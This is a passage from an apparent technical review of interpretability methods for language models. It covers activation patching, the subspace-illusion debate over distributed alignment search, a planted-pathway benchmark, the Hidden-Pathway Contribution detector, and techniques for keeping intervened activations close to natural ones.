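They illustrate this by extending the network with a third class, C, and a number c that comes from the context. The class scores are

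y_A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

y_B = 0.25

y_C = u₃ + c − 1

The highest score determines the class, and A wins a tie with B. For B1 + δ, u₃ is 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The network gives the intended answer, A, when c is below 0.75, and answers C when c is above 0.75. On natural activations u₃ is zero, and C can't win unless c exceeds 1.25. When c is between 0.75 and 1.25, the network therefore answers C only because the patch has activated the hidden neuron.

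A researcher who tested the patch only in contexts where c is below 0.75 would never see this. Researchers can't test every context in a real model, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting any divergence outside the null space.

### Patching one half of a cancelling pair

The hidden pathway doesn't have to be a silent neuron. In another example by Grant and colleagues, a layer computes

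y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and the model's decision depends on the sign of y. On natural inputs h₁ and h₂ vary, but they are always equal, so their contributions cancel. The decision really depends on the average of h₃ and h₄.

The natural activations (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 3, −1, −1) give y = 1 and y = −1, respectively. Patching only h₂ from the second into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), which changes y to −1 and flips the decision. A full patch would give the same y, but here h₃ and h₄ haven't changed. A researcher could conclude that h₂ normally determines the decision.

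The patch moved the activation by 2, half the distance of 4 between the two natural activations. Each coordinate of the patched activation also has a value that occurs naturally. However, h₁ and h₂ are always equal in natural activations, and the patch made them differ.

Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practice, though it could arise if natural activations vary in only a few directions. But the example shows how a patch can combine two directions with different roles. In natural activations, h₁ and h₂ only move together, which has no effect on y. Patching h₂ alone combines this shared movement with one that pushes them apart, which changes y.

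### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that methods such as distributed alignment search (DAS) can find misleading combinations of this kind in language models. If h is the original activation, h′ is the source activation and v is a direction of length 1, a patch along v gives

ĥ = h + (v · h′ − v · h)v

The patch can work only if v meets two conditions. The activations h and h′ must differ along v, or the term in brackets is zero. Moving along v must also be able to affect the output. If the model represents a concept along v and uses it, v meets both conditions. But v can also meet them by combining two unrelated directions:

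- A disconnected direction differs between h and h′ but has no effect on later computation, because it lies in the null space of everything downstream.
- A dormant direction can change the output but has nearly the same value for h and h′.

Patching along either the disconnected direction or the dormant direction alone does nothing. In a patch along their sum, the difference in the disconnected direction determines the size of the change, and part of that change is in the dormant direction. The model then receives a signal it never receives on natural inputs.

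Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its hidden activation (h₁, h₂, h₃) is (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The component h₁ is disconnected from the output, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the signal. For an input x = 1 and a source input x′ = 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching h₃ from the source gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected.

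We next patch along the combined direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two activations have projections of 1/√2 and 5/√2 onto it, so the patch adds (4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0). The result is (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is also the expected answer, but h₃ still has its original value of 1.

Choosing the patch with the smaller perturbation would select the wrong one. Patching along the combined direction moves the activation by 2.83, while patching h₃ moves it by 4. The combined patch also leaves the activation closer to the line that contains all natural activations, at a distance of 2.45 instead of 2.83. Patching h₃ creates an unnatural state too, since h₁ and h₃ are always equal on natural inputs, but this is harmless because the output does not depend on h₁.

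DAS could learn either direction, since both produce the predicted output. Makelov and colleagues also prove that the strongest illusory patch mixes the disconnected and dormant directions equally. The patch's effect is proportional to cos θ sin θ, where θ is the angle from the disconnected direction, and this product reaches its maximum of one half at 45 degrees.

The hidden layer of an MLP has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, it has 3,072 neurons, but the output matrix maps their values to an update with only 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, have no effect on the update. Makelov and colleagues expect illusory directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. The MLP receives the signal, so its neurons will usually vary with the concept, and its output matrix can write in almost any direction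 the later component reads.

### Name positions in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, where the S-inhibition heads send the name movers information about whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. They used DAS to find a single direction that carries this position in each of two places, the neurons of the layer-8 MLP and the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

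The researchers patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured the percentage of the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names that patching removed. A value above 100% means the average patch reversed the model's preference. They tested the directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
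|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Part of it that the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Part of it that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The learned MLP direction clearly affected the logits, but most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part. Copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the original answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. It was also similar to the direction that most affects the name movers' attention (cosine similarity 0.78), and only the S-inhibition heads wrote the name position to it.

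The MLP's output is more direct evidence of a hidden pathway. Without a patch, the MLP wrote only a weak signal about name position in the direction that affects the name movers. After the patch, this signal became strong and pointed the opposite way.

Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones of a similar scale and trained a new direction in its neurons. They kept the real MLP's output and added only the change that the patch caused in the random MLP. This patch had an even larger effect than patching the original direction. Finding a direction that works is therefore weak evidence of what the real MLP has learned. Letting DAS use 100 dimensions didn't solve the problem either. The patch removed 62% of the logit difference, but only 17% when they separated the disconnected and readable parts and patched both.

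### Factual recall and model editing

Makelov and colleagues tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL with 40 pairs of facts from eight relations. They patched an MLP activation along a learned direction, from the last token of one subject into the prompt for another, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This often changed the answer, but the effect largely vanished when they patched the whole activation or only the part that the output matrix uses.

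They connect this result to ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for editing facts in a model's weights. ROME changes an MLP's output matrix from W to W + abᵀ. For an activation x, this adds (b · x)a to the MLP's output. The added term is the fixed direction a multiplied by a number that depends on x. A patch along v has the same form, since it adds Wv multiplied by the difference in projections onto v.

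In layers 20 to 35, a closely related subspace intervention reproduced ROME's effect well. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of its direction that lies in the null space of W, the intervention almost entirely failed. This may explain why earlier researchers could edit facts successfully in layers that didn't seem to store them. It's fine for an editing method to use a dormant pathway, because the aim is to change the model, but a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer.

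### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations generally vary in directions that later computation ignores, so a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part. On this view, Makelov and colleagues found facts about how the network distributes information, which DAS should be able to discover.

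They support this with the copying network. Its faithful direction is h₃, or (0, 0, 1), which splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a readable part (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x′ = 5 into x = 1 along the readable part gives an output of 1.8, so 80% of the effect disappears. By the test that Makelov and colleagues used, the faithful direction would count as illusory.

This calculation depends on keeping the readable part at its reduced length of 0.45. Patching along the subspace it spans requires a direction of length 1, (0, 2, 1)/√5. The patched activation is then (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the full effect remains. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the loss of effect, but the direct calculation contradicts this.

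However, rescaling doesn't fix the test in this network. The output is a single number, so the readable part of every direction points along (0, 2, 1), and the illusory direction also gives an output of 5 and passes the test. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the faithful direction. Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't identify the faithful direction here, but not because the test always rejects that direction. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the readable space has 768 dimensions, but the loss of an effect still needs support from other evidence.

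They argue that finding a direction that flips only 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, and note that the fraction of the logit difference removed can be misleading. A patch that lowers the correct answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference but hardly affects the model. This second objection is weaker for GPT-2, whose average logit difference was about 3.5. Removing 46.7% of that lowers the odds for the correct name from about 33:1 to about 6.5:1. Makelov and colleagues argue that such an effect matters even if it rarely flips the answer, because several components normally share the task.

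The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Unlike in the IOI experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may have been trained only to return the source answer, and would probably fail on other facts. The experiment still shows that an output can change in the predicted way through a disconnected part, but it is weak evidence about DAS trained on many examples and tested on new ones.

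Wu and colleagues also repeated the IOI experiment and obtained similar results. The direction they learned in the residual stream after layer 8 flipped about 70% of answers, while the one they learned in the MLP flipped about 4%. Both groups therefore agree that the residual stream carries the name position and that the MLP direction rarely changes the answer. Despite their disagreement, Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

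### What remains in dispute

The two sides disagree about how to describe a direction whose effect normally disappears. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their algebra allows two descriptions. The patch may create a signal in an unused pathway, or it may change only one of two real signals about name position in the MLP that normally cancel each other. Patching the whole MLP can't distinguish these, because it has little effect in either case.

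They consider cancellation less likely because it would have to occur in many MLPs, and the random-weights experiment shows that the direction doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned. These are good reasons not to treat the direction as a discovery about that MLP, but they don't rule out cancelling signals. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported examples as evidence of latent causal structure.

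Whether the divergence is harmful again depends on the claim. The claim that changing the direction affects the model's preference between the names holds under either description. But the evidence is against the claim that the model normally uses this MLP to signal to the name movers which position to ignore. Copying the whole MLP activation also copies the source value along the learned direction, yet it doesn't move the answer towards the other name.

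Wu and colleagues recommend requiring high accuracy on new examples. This would exclude the MLP direction in GPT-2 but not every illusory direction. In the copying network, the combined direction gives the predicted output for every pair of inputs, so it would score 100%. Makelov and colleagues recommend checking more than the final output and using DAS at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, which all information at a token position has to pass through.

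Even the copying network doesn't have a single correct interpretation. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating its coordinates makes the combined direction carry the signal, while the other two coordinates become disconnected and dormant. Wu and colleagues take this as a case where one network has several valid explanations. In a language model, a similar rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues reject this because they regard attention heads and MLPs as meaningful units with different functions. Their argument that the direction is an illusion therefore depends partly on that assumption, which the patching results alone can't establish.

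## Testing whether a successful intervention used the model's own mechanism

A researcher can find a hidden pathway in a three-neuron network by calculating every value by hand. A language model is too large for that, and nobody has a list of its hidden pathways to check a detector against. Grant and colleagues acknowledged that they had no principled way to decide which divergences are harmful for any given claim. Liu and Chen therefore added hidden pathways to pretrained models, so that they knew which interventions relied on those pathways. Their September 2026 preprint has not been peer reviewed.

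### The planted-pathway benchmark

Liu and Chen planted pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The model chooses between "he" and "she" in the pronoun task, and between a singular and a plural verb in the agreement task. An intervention succeeds if it makes the model prefer the opposite answer. The decision margin is the logit of this intended answer minus the logit of the other answer, so it is positive when the intervention succeeds.

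Each planted pathway involves 24 neurons in an MLP two or four layers after the intervention site. It stays silent on every benchmark prompt. If an intervention pushes the activation past its natural range along a chosen direction, the pathway changes the logit difference by 3 for each natural standard deviation of overshoot. The pathways belong to four families:

- Silent pathways use neurons that are inactive on all the benchmark prompts.
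- Hijack pathways drive normally active neurons beyond their natural range.
- Distributed pathways spread the signal over many normally active neurons.
- In-range pathways use unusual combinations of values while every neuron stays within its own natural range.

Switching the planted pathway off shows how much an intervention depends on it. If the margin is 2 logits with the pathway on and −1 with it off, the pathway supplied 3 logits, and the intervention would have failed without it. If the margin is 1.5 with the pathway off, the model's own computation supplied three quarters of the original margin. Liu and Chen call an intervention pathway-dominated if the planted pathway supplies more than half of the margin. A wrong-mechanism success is an intervention that produces the expected answer through the planted pathway.

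They ran about 1.4 million interventions in more than 900 configurations, which differed in model, task, site, pathway and random seed. The interventions included full patches, mean-difference patches and several versions of DAS.

The main measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Suppose the detector's score is a distance, two wrong-mechanism successes have distances of 3 and 5, and three genuine ones have distances of 4, 6 and 9. The wrong-mechanism success has the larger distance in only one of the six possible pairs (5 against 4), so the AUROC is 1/6, or about 0.17. Chance is 0.5, and an AUROC well below that means the detector tends to score genuine successes higher than wrong-mechanism ones.

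### Distance at the intervention site

Among successful interventions, those that used the wrong mechanism were usually closer to the natural activations than the genuine ones were. This is the opposite of what would be expected if unrealistic activations caused wrong-mechanism successes. On the pronoun task, nearest-neighbour distance and the local-PCA residual scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying wrong-mechanism successes, for every model and pathway family. On the agreement task, they scored between 0.20 and 0.47 in GPT-2 and Qwen, and between 0.47 and 0.62 in the Pythia models.

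Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. They didn't test this explanation directly. The strength of the planted pathways may also matter. Liu and Chen used only one strength, 3 logits per standard deviation, which needs little overshoot to change an answer. With weaker pathways, interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism would need larger moves, and distance might become a better indicator of which mechanism was used.

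The same two distances were much better at identifying pathway-dominated interventions when the comparison included failed interventions, scoring 0.65 to 0.84 for silent, hijack and distributed pathways. Many failed interventions presumably change too little to activate the pathway or flip the answer, so distance separates them easily. But a researcher usually wants to know whether a successful intervention used the model's own mechanism, and a detector that works on all interventions can fail at that.

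More elaborate measures at the site gave inconsistent results. In Qwen, Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.28 to 0.38 among successes for the silent, hijack and distributed families. Grant and colleagues' algorithm, which adds the leftover part of a patch to natural activations and checks whether the result changes, scored from 0.23 to 0.87 across the benchmark.

These results matter for software that screens interventions by distance. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags a patched activation when its Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if the effect is at least a tenth of the original score difference, and harmless otherwise. An intervention that flips an answer easily passes this effect threshold, so the label of a successful intervention depends only on its distance. The distance cutoff is also far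 too low if the library applies its published formula without rescaling, because a natural activation with 768 coordinates typically has a distance of about 28, and nearly all natural activations would exceed 2.

### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen propose a test called Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC). It measures how much of the decision depends on neurons after the intervention site taking values that they don't take when the model gives the same answer naturally. Researchers can use it without knowing where a hidden pathway is or whether one exists.

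The researcher first runs the unmodified model on ordinary prompts and groups the runs by answer. For each downstream MLP neuron i, the researcher records a low quantile lᵢ and a high quantile uᵢ of its values in each group. These limits define the neuron's natural range for each answer.

The next step is to run the intervention and record the margin M for the intended answer. The researcher then repeats it while clamping every downstream neuron to its range for that answer:

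z̃ᵢ = min(max(zᵢ, lᵢ), uᵢ)

A value above the range becomes uᵢ, a value below it becomes lᵢ, and a value inside it stays the same. If the margin after clamping is M_clamped, and the median margin in natural runs is M_natural, then

HPC = (M − M_clamped) / M_natural

Suppose the intervention tries to change "he" to "she", and natural runs that answer "she" have a median margin of 2. In those runs, one neuron takes values between 0 and 0.5, and each unit of its activity adds 2 logits to the margin for "she". The intervention raises the neuron to 2 and produces a margin of 1.5. Clamping the neuron to 0.5 removes 1.5 × 2 = 3 logits, so the margin falls to −1.5 and the model answers "he" again. HPC is 3/2 = 1.5. If another intervention produced the same margin but raised the neuron only to 0.6, clamping would remove only 0.2 logits, and HPC would be 0.1.

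An unusual neuron value changes HPC only if it affects the answer. This is an advantage over distance measured in the downstream layers, which counts unusual activity equally whether or not the decision depends on it. When Liu and Chen tested such a distance, it scored 0.86 to 0.99 at finding pathway-dominated interventions for the silent, hijack and distributed families, but only 0.57 to 0.94 at separating wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. HPC scored 0.82 to 1.00 on the second task in every model.

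A simpler version of HPC silences only neurons that are never active on ordinary prompts. It finds silent pathways, but scored between 0.51 and 0.77 on hijack and distributed pathways, because those use neurons that are normally active. Clamping these neurons to their natural range limits them without switching them off.

The HPC scores are averages over configurations, and they are lower when the interventions are pooled. On GPT-2's pronoun task, the pooled scores for silent, hijack and distributed pathways were 0.68 to 0.77. Much of the drop may come from the pooling method, which ranks interventions within each configuration and then compares ranks across configurations. For example, if 90 of 100 successes used the wrong mechanism in one configuration and 10 of 100 did in another, a detector that separated them perfectly from genuine successes within each configuration would still have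 a pooled AUROC of only 0.68. Many wrong-mechanism successes in the first configuration would rank lower than genuine ones in the second.

Some scores also varied with the hardware. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration with the same code and seed on a different graphics processor, HPC's score among successes fell from 0.86 to 0.76, and the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66. They attribute such differences to the hardware's effect on the calculated principal components and on DAS training. Results from a single configuration are therefore weak evidence, although the ranking of the detectors was stable across the three seeds they ran on the larger models.

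### When every neuron stays in range

Three of the four families push individual neurons outside their natural ranges, which is what HPC checks for. Liu and Chen describe these three families as sanity checks and consider the in-range family the informative test.

Suppose two neurons vary between 0 and 1 on natural inputs but always add up to 1, as in (0.2, 0.8) or (0.7, 0.3). A hidden pathway responds when their sum exceeds 1. Setting both to 0.9 activates the pathway, but each value is still within its natural range, so clamping changes nothing and HPC is zero.

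One could replace the clamped ranges with a projection onto natural combinations of values. In the example, the closest point on the line where the two values add up to 1 is (0.5, 0.5), which switches the pathway off. The margin lost through this projection then replaces the margin lost through clamping. Liu and Chen tried projecting onto one flat surface found by PCA for each answer, and onto a local surface fitted to nearby natural examples. The local surface can follow a curved natural region more closely.

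The table shows how well three detectors separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones for in-range pathways in the larger models. The values are AUROCs averaged over three seeds.

| Model and task | Local-PCA distance at the site | HPC with clamped ranges | HPC with local projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
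| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

Local projection did better than clamping in every row, but it was no better than chance on Qwen's pronoun task, and no other detector was reliably better than chance there. Only 6 of the 24 Qwen configurations for that task had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score, so the estimate is less certain than the others. On GPT-2's pronoun task, local projection scored only 0.57.

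GPT-2's agreement task seems to be an exception, since clamping had an AUROC of 0.94 on in-range pathways. But only 1.5% of those wrong-mechanism successes had an HPC above 1, the threshold that Liu and Chen use when they don't know the right answer, so a researcher who applied it would have missed almost all of them. The AUROC was high because their scores were usually higher than those of genuine successes, even though they were still small.

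### What DAS training finds

A patch copied from another prompt may activate a hidden pathway by accident. DAS is more likely to activate one because its training searches for whatever direction produces the intended answer. Liu and Chen trained DAS directions on models with planted pathways and tested them on separate prompt pairs. The ranges below cover the silent, hijack and distributed families.

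| Model | Success rate, pronouns | Pathway-dominated share of successes, pronouns | Pathway-dominated share of successes, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 87–91% | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 70–78% | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 70–85% | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33–39% | 95–100% | 47–76% |

In the GPT-2 pronoun test, at least nine in ten of DAS's successes came mainly from a pathway that the model never used on the benchmark prompts. A researcher who looked only at the success rate would miss this and conclude that DAS had found the model's representation of gender. Testing on new prompts didn't reveal the problem, because the pathway worked on those too. This weakens Wu, Geiger and colleagues' earlier recommendation to rely on high accuracy on new examples.

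On the agreement task, DAS mostly did not use the planted pathways in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong. In-range pathways also accounted for fewer successes than the other families, 6% to 25% on the pronoun task. The optimiser therefore doesn't always find a hidden pathway, but it tends to find one that is easier to use than the model's own mechanism.

A direction can also activate a pathway that was absent from the model when the direction was trained. Liu and Chen trained DAS on unmodified GPT-2, then applied the direction, with overshoot, to the version with planted pathways. The intervention succeeded on 39% to 47% of the pronoun examples for the silent, hijack and distributed families, and 56% to 77% of those successes were pathway-dominated. Pushing too far along a direction can therefore give misleading results even when the direction reflects a real feature.

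They then prevented DAS from using either the direction it had learned on the clean model or the 32 main directions of natural variation at the site. On GPT-2's pronoun task, this restricted DAS still succeeded on 12% to 26% of examples with the same three families, and every success was pathway-dominated. This reproduces the subspace illusion of Makelov and colleagues under controlled conditions. But on agreement in the Pythia models, only 20% to 51% of the restricted successes were pathway-dominated, so success after such a restriction can also come from genuine information outside the excluded directions.

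The training objective helps explain why DAS finds such strong directions. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a larger effect keeps reducing the loss even after the answer has flipped. *Whose Effect Is It?* compares learned directions with patching the whole activation, which requires no training. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single learned direction, patched just before the output, changed the log odds of the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input did.

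Patching along a learned direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation, even without a hidden pathway. To a first approximation, the effects of patching orthogonal parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. If the whole patch moves the logit difference by 4 and the learned direction moves it by 6, the rest moves it by about −2. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match the effect of switching the whole input, rather than to minimize cross-entropy, removed most of this excess. Comparing a learned direction with a whole-activation patch can therefore show that training has exaggerated an effect, but an effect smaller than that of the whole patch may still depend on a hidden pathway.

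### Penalising unnatural downstream activity

If downstream activity can reveal a hidden pathway, DAS training can also penalise it. On GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a term to the loss:

total loss = DAS loss + λ · downstream distance

The downstream distance measures how far later MLP activations are from the natural PCA surface for the intended answer, averaged over the layers and relative to the activations' size. λ was set to 5. The penalty pushes the later layers to resemble natural runs with that answer, without giving DAS any information about which pathway was planted.

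On pronouns with silent, hijack and distributed pathways, the penalty cut the pathway-dominated share of successes from 98.5–100% to 4.5–4.7%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. Most of the directions' success therefore didn't depend on the planted pathway, even though directions from ordinary training had relied on it almost entirely. The fall in the pathway-dominated share is more informative than the fall in the success rate, because the labels came from switching the pathway off rather than from the penalised distance.

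The penalty was much less effective when Liu and Chen excluded the genuine directions. With hijack pathways, restricted DAS succeeded on 66% of examples without the penalty and 17% with it, but all the remaining successes were pathway-dominated. With distributed pathways, success fell only from 34.5% to 30%, and 92% of the remaining successes were pathway-dominated. The penalty can steer training towards the model's own mechanism when that mechanism is available, but it doesn't reliably prevent success when the mechanism is unavailable.

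These experiments used one intervention layer and one pathway layer, with two seeds for pronouns. They also provide little evidence about in-range pathways, because unrestricted DAS produced no pathway-dominated successes with that family in these runs, even without the penalty. An optimiser trained against a downstream distance could in principle find pathways that the distance doesn't detect.

### Unmodified models

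Planted pathways show what a detector can find, but not how often hidden pathways affect real experiments. The reliability of a warning depends on that frequency. Suppose a detector flags 90% of successes that use a hidden pathway and 10% of those that use the model's own mechanism. If 10 in 1,000 successes use a hidden pathway, the detector will flag 9 of them and 99 of the others, so only about 8% of its warnings will be correct.

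Liu and Chen counted successful interventions with an HPC above 1 in the four models without planted pathways. An HPC above 1 means that neurons outside their ranges contribute more to the decision than a typical natural margin. They also included the indirect object identification task for every model except Pythia-1.4B. For full patches, mean-difference patches and DAS, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task had an HPC above 1, and none did in Qwen.

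In a control with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes from silent, hijack and distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% from in-range pathways. The low figures above are therefore good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks rarely depend on strong out-of-range activity in the neurons the test covers, but almost no evidence about unusual combinations of in-range values.

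The threshold can also miss cases where out-of-range activity decides the answer. If an intervention produces a margin half the size of the natural margin, and clamping reduces it by three quarters of the natural margin, the answer flips back but HPC is only 0.75. It would make sense to report how often clamping reverses the answer, along with the share of cases with HPC above 1.

Restricted DAS gave a different result in Qwen. Liu and Chen excluded the clean DAS direction and either the largest direction of natural variation or the four largest. On agreement, 49 of 154 successes had an HPC above 1 when they excluded one direction of natural variation, and 47 of 155 did when they excluded four, about 30% each. On pronouns, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All these cases occurred at the final token in layer 20, where ordinary DAS had produced only 2 such cases in 808 successes.

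In these cases, the intervention drove normally active neurons outside their usual ranges, as a hijack pathway does. None of the cases depended on normally silent neurons. The local-PCA distance at the site was also 2.5 to 7 times that of full patches, but this is weaker evidence because a full patch copies a natural activation and should have a small distance anyway.

Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows which mechanism produced them. On agreement, when they excluded one direction, a single configuration out of twelve supplied more than a third of the restricted successes, so the cases may reflect something specific to a few training runs. When they excluded 32 directions, only 2 of 55 successes had an HPC above 1. That share should have risen if removing genuine information left DAS with mostly hidden pathways, but the out-of-range activity may have depended on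 some of the newly excluded directions.

When Liu and Chen excluded one main direction in Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task. None of those 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. The most likely explanation is that the answer's natural representation extends beyond one direction, as in the planted agreement experiments.

HPC also covers only part of each model. Liu and Chen clamped MLP neurons only at the final token. In the two largest models, they clamped only every second MLP layer after the site. Their test can therefore miss a pathway through attention or at another token. This may matter for DAS, because *Whose Effect Is It?* found that DAS inside the network often had a larger effect than patching the whole activation, mostly through attention, even at some sites where the whole patch had no significant effect.

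### How later layers respond to clamping

Clamping is itself an intervention, and later layers may respond to it. When later components make up for the loss of an earlier one, researchers call it self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) measured this on 1,209 factual prompts by ablating one layer at a time and adding up the changes in the later layers' direct effects on the answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair in many later layers of different models, but describes it as imperfect and noisy.

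If later layers restore some of the margin that clamping removes, HPC underestimates how much the out-of-range neurons contributed. Liu and Chen warn that the later layers' response can also make the test overestimate the dependence on those neurons, which is a particular concern for the Qwen candidates.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) describe an effect that could cause errors in both directions. They took one or two neurons that strongly affect whether a model judges a statement true or false, and moved their values in steps from those for true statements towards those for false ones, and vice versa. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the contributions of 68 of 81 later directions changed roughly linearly with the signal. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. The opposing directions already did so in the normal run, so removing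 the signal also removed their opposition, which makes the ablation look as if it triggered a repair.

Suppose an out-of-range neuron directly adds 3 logits to the margin, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.6. Clamping away the first neuron's excess also removes that subtraction, so the margin falls by only 2.4. If the later neuron had added 0.6 instead, the margin would have fallen by 3.6. HPC includes the later neuron's response in both cases, so it may differ from the direct contribution of the out-of-range activity. The straight-line result may not apply exactly to HPC, because Ahmad and colleagues established it within the natural range and found that the response levelled off further out, where clamping starts.

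A low HPC also doesn't show that the model normally uses the patched direction, because ordinary inputs may rarely take that route. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) tests natural use more directly by blocking the route between the component that writes a piece of information and the one that reads it. If blocking the route reduces the writing component's effect and restoring the correct information brings the effect back, the model probably uses that route. The paper compares these routes with control routes matched for layer, norm, rank and how easily patching them changes the output, since blocking any sensitive route could damage the answer. Applying this test to the Qwen candidates could show whether the neurons that left their ranges normally carry information about singular and plural.

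## Bringing intervened activations closer to natural ones

A researcher can correct an unrealistic activation before later layers process it, or train the intervention to produce more realistic activations. Both methods remove whatever doesn't match some description of natural activations. This can include part of the intended edit, or information about the prompt that the original activation carried.

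### Limiting or rescaling the change

The simplest correction limits the length of the change. If ‖ĥ − h‖ exceeds a limit r, the researcher replaces ĥ with

h + r(ĥ − h)/‖ĥ − h‖

Scaling down the change reduces its strength but keeps its direction. Because natural variation differs between directions, *In-Distribution Steering* limits the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for those differences.

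Renormalising multiplies ĥ by ‖h‖/‖ĥ‖, which restores the original norm. Suppose the edit adds an orthogonal vector as long as the activation. The sum is 1.41 times as long as the original activation, so renormalising shrinks both parts by 29%, including whatever the original activation carried about the prompt. Aparin and Gaintseva also found that, for rotated activations, a natural norm isn't always better.

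A third option is to limit where the activation ends up along the steering vector. When Herbster and colleagues move a token to a target position, they use μ⁺ + ασ⁺, where μ⁺ and σ⁺ are the mean and standard deviation of the positions of good answers. The strength α is therefore the number of natural standard deviations beyond the average good answer. Everything orthogonal to the steering vector stays the same, which preserves other information but can't repair a mismatch between the new position and the other coordinates.

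### Projecting onto natural activations

Projection replaces the altered activation with a nearby point that fits the natural data. With principal components, the corrected activation is

μ + P(ĥ − μ)

where μ is the natural mean and P keeps only the main directions of natural variation. This removes any part of the edit that lies in directions where natural activations hardly vary. It doesn't limit how far the edit goes in the remaining directions, and it may erase information that varies little but matters to later layers.

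In Makelov and colleagues' copying network, projection can affect a faithful patch as well as a misleading one. The network's natural activations have the form (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Both patches were meant to change the output from 1 to 5.

| Patch | Patched activation | Output | After projection | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, on h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
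| Misleading, on h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | (2, 0, 2) | 2 |

Projection removes the dormant signal in h₂, so the misleading patch keeps only a quarter of its effect. But the faithful patch also loses half of its effect, because it made h₁ and h₃ differ and the projection averages them. Both corrected activations are natural, but they correspond to inputs of 3 and 2 rather than 5.

Copying the nearest stored activation guarantees a vector that the model has produced, but it discards the details of the current prompt. Averaging several neighbours is smoother, but if the region of natural activations is curved, the average can lie outside it.

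*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) removes the parts of a steering vector to which the model's behaviour is most sensitive. It computes the second derivatives of a behavioural loss with respect to the vector, finds the directions of highest curvature and removes the vector's component along them. In typical settings, this shortened the vector by less than 3% but cut the curvature along it by a median factor of four. The trimmed vectors outperformed ordinary ones in open-ended generation in all 25 conditions tested.

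An edit with a small norm can therefore have a large effect if it is in a sensitive direction. But natural activations may also vary along that direction, in which case removing it from the edit could make the result less natural.

### Steering along curved paths

A straight line between two natural activations can pass through unnatural ones. Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week at equal intervals around a circle. The midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, far from the point for any day. A path around the circle passes through Wednesday and Thursday instead.

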